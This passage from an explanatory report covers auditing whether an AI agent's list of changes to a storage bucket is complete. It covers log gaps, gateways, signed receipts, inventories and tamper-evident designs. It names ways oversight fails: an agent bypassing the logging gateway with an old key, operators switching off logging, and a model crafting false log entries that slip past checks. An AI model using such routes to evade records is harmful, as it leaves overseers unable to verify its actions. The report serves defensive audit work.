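In another version of the case, an administrator turns on write events on 10 October, and every entry from then on matches a line on the list. The claim that the list is complete for all of October is UNDECIDABLE, because an unlisted deletion on 5 October would have left no entry. The lines for the first days of the month are also unconfirmed, though that doesn't make them false. Under the same conditions as before, the evidence could support the claim of completeness for 11 to 31 October. Starting on 11 October allows time for the new setting to take effect.

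A partial log can still contradict the full claim. If the log shows that the agent deleted an unlisted object on 20 October, the list doesn't include every object the agent changed in October, whatever happened before the 10th.

Expired entries leave a similar gap. If write events were logged throughout October but the provider keeps them for only 30 days, an auditor who exports the log on 15 November gets nothing from before 16 October. Part of the 16th may also be missing, so the narrower claim covers 17 to 31 October. In this case the missing entries once existed, and the firm may have a copy in its monitoring system. If the firm saved AWS's signed digest files, it can use them to show that a log file existed, but not what was in it.

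| State of the log | Verdict for all of October | Narrower claim the evidence could support |
|---|---|---|
| Data events off | UNDECIDABLE | The agent's account did not change the bucket's settings |
| Write events on all month, three unlisted deletions | UNDECIDABLE, or CONTRADICTED if the agent made one of them | 4,248 of the listed changes took place |
| Write events on from 10 October, all entries match | UNDECIDABLE | The list is complete for 11 to 31 October |
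| Entries from before 16 October expired, the rest match | UNDECIDABLE | The list is complete for 17 to 31 October |

These verdicts follow from the definitions, but nobody has yet measured how well auditors apply them. Zhao didn't test the method, but proposes doing so by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### When the operator chooses what the provider records

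A cloud provider's log only partly fits Zhao's model of an independent writer, because the firm that runs the agent can often choose what the provider records.

If the firm can't edit the history of logging settings, that history can make up for much of this by showing when write-event logging was on and which accounts it covered. For those periods and accounts, it is reasonable to treat the data events as independent. For the rest, the provider's log can't support a claim of completeness, even if the provider is trustworthy.

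This test works only if the settings history still exists and the agent's team can't delete the stored data events. A firm can strengthen the evidence by putting another team in charge of both the logging settings and the storage. An AWS organisation trail does this for the settings, because users in the agent's own account can't change it.

Sometimes the agent and the log come from the same company, as when Microsoft records what Copilot does. The customer can't alter those entries, so the log may be independent of the customer, but it isn't independent of Microsoft, which would matter in a dispute about a fault in Copilot.

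*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that a record's label state who checked it, what evidence they used, how separate they are from the agent, and when they stopped checking, rather than just "verified". If full independence is impossible, the label should also state the shared assumptions and the remaining risk. For bucket B, a useful label might read: "Internal audit compared the list with the provider's write events for 11 to 31 October. The agent's team could change the logging settings during that time, but the settings history shows no changes."

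A copy held by an outside party can also expose an operator who tampers with a log. Dai and colleagues could have rewritten their own outside log, so they checked it against the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs. Every copy matched exactly. For bucket B, such copies could show that the model output a request to delete a contract, but not that the storage service deleted it.

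### Gateways and signed receipts

A gateway stands between an agent and the services it uses, and records each request before passing it on. It could record the agent's writes to bucket B even if the provider's data events were off.

Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a gateway that some of them developed. It checks each tool call against the firm's rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. It also signs a record of each call, including its full arguments and output. Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median delay, a month's 4,250 changes would take about 35 seconds longer in total. The gateway also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen this evidence.

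A gateway's log is complete only if the agent can't bypass the gateway. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues blocked every network route except the one through their logging proxy, and none of the 84 runs made a connection outside it. A firm could do something similar for bucket B by giving write access only to the gateway. Even then, the log would omit deletions made by the bucket's lifecycle rules and changes a cloud function makes to objects after an upload. And if the agent's team runs the gateway, its log isn't independent of the party being audited.

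*Notarized Agents* proposes that the service receiving a request should sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The agent's operator can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the service's key. But a receipt proves only that one action took place. An owner who finds no receipts can't tell whether the agent was idle or the service issued none. A dishonest service could also help the operator hide actions. The paper concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts at all.

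### Comparing the bucket before and after

A firm that saved an inventory of bucket B on 1 October can compare it with the bucket's contents at the end of the month. If the inventory includes a fingerprint of each object, the comparison shows which objects were added, deleted or changed. This method needs no log and can detect changes that bypassed a gateway.

If nothing but the agent could write to the bucket, one changed object missing from the list contradicts the October claim. But finding no such object doesn't support the claim, because the comparison misses anything the agent reversed. The agent could have created a file on 8 October and deleted it on the 9th, or overwritten a price list and later restored the original, and both inventories would look normal. Daily inventories would catch more of these changes, but would still miss any that were reversed between one inventory and the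 next.

The comparison also can't show who made a change. If employees use bucket B too, one of them may be responsible for a missing contract, and the claim is UNDECIDABLE without another record. The comparison doesn't detect reads either, which doesn't affect this claim but would affect a claim that the agent opened only three files.

Dai and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much such a comparison can reveal. They asked AI models to identify the fault that a coding agent had been working on. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 17% of runs when given only the final code, 64% when given the output of a failing test from before the run and a diff of the code, and 91% when given the harness's record. The models had to name a fault rather than list changes, so these rates don't apply directly to bucket B. They do suggest that before-and-after evidence is useful but leaves out much of what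 happened in between.

### Recovery from partial evidence

If records are missing, an investigator may still learn something from what survives. Nian and colleagues describe implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signal in the text each AI agent generates. Someone with the right key can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a document, even if the names and turn markers are gone.

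In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens, the word fragments that models write, to the correct agent. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, accuracy fell to 21% to 25%, compared with 0% to about 4% for other methods. The method could help establish which agent wrote a disputed report, but it can't recover a deleted object from bucket B, because a deletion produces no text to analyse.

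Even when some records are missing, the rest can sometimes limit what a system could have done. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a way to calculate these limits. Every action that took place must fall within them, and they should get tighter as more records become available. Tallam's implementation met both requirements in a thousand synthetic workflows, but nobody has shown this for a real company's agents. The method also has to distinguish a missing record from evidence that no action took place.

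Permissions can similarly limit what the agent could have changed in bucket B. If the agent could write only to the "reports" folder throughout October, it could not have deleted a contract from the "contracts" folder. The firm could make that narrower claim even without data events, if it can show which permissions were in force and that the agent had no other credential.

### Designs said to be complete by construction

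Some designs try to prevent gaps instead of finding them later. Tallam describes records as "complete by construction" because one component decides on every action and records each decision. The systems that carry out the decision then add the outcome to the record, so completeness doesn't depend on each developer remembering to log.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives a formal proof for a related design. A controlling agent accepts or rejects proposals from other agents, and each decision about changing the system's shared state produces exactly one log entry. No other agent can write to the log, and nobody can remove an entry.

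A log can record every decision and still miss some changes. If the controlling agent approves a new lifecycle rule for bucket B, the log correctly records one decision but doesn't list the objects the rule deletes. An approved request can also fail, leaving an entry for a change that never happened.

Such guarantees also cover only what the recorder can observe. If the agent's program still has an old key to bucket B, it can write to the bucket without asking for a decision. *HANSARD* places recorders at five points, including model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, but it acknowledges that the absence of other channels is an assumption. Tallam supports the architecture's main guarantees with structural arguments, not formal proofs.

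These designs are still an improvement, because an auditor can test whether a bypass exists. For bucket B, the auditor could try to write a test object with each credential the agent's program can reach. If any attempt succeeds without a log entry, the log is not complete by construction. If all attempts fail, the claim is better supported, though the auditor may have overlooked a credential.

### The objections of cost and privacy

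At AWS's price for data events, recording the changes to bucket B would cost less than half a cent for 4,262 entries. Dai and colleagues' outside log needed about 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked. The version they stored took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the team kept each copy.

Staff time is probably the greater cost, because someone has to investigate the entries that don't match. In the test with 115 altered records, the checks at first also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals, mostly because of one harmless kind of entry. Further exemptions reduced the 37 false alarms to one, but the team wrote some of those exemptions after reading the records. A firm would probably also need time to refine its rules for matching an agent's list to a provider's log.

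Each exemption could also let a false entry go undetected. Dai and colleagues gave a model their rules and asked it to add false entries that the checks would miss. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence succeeded. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

Privacy places a tighter limit on what a firm should record. Zhao recommends that the independent record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, and that the firm restrict access and retention. For the October claim, the fields are the object's name, the operation, the time, the account, the outcome and, if people share the account, a session ID. The log doesn't need the contents of any object. Leaving out object names too would protect more personal information, but then nobody could match the entries to the list.

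Encryption and hashing can limit what outsiders learn. *Notarized Agents* stores hashes of an action's inputs and outputs instead of the full text, and encrypts each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it. *aiAuthZ* makes the detailed contents of old entries unrecoverable but keeps the entries themselves, so their hash chain still verifies. Nian and colleagues say they haven't established which privacy techniques preserve enough detail for an audit.

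Erasing details can also make a claim impossible to check later. If the erased details include object names, an auditor can still count the deletions in October but can no longer tell which objects they affected. A firm that erases names after 90 days needs to compare the agent's list with the log before then.
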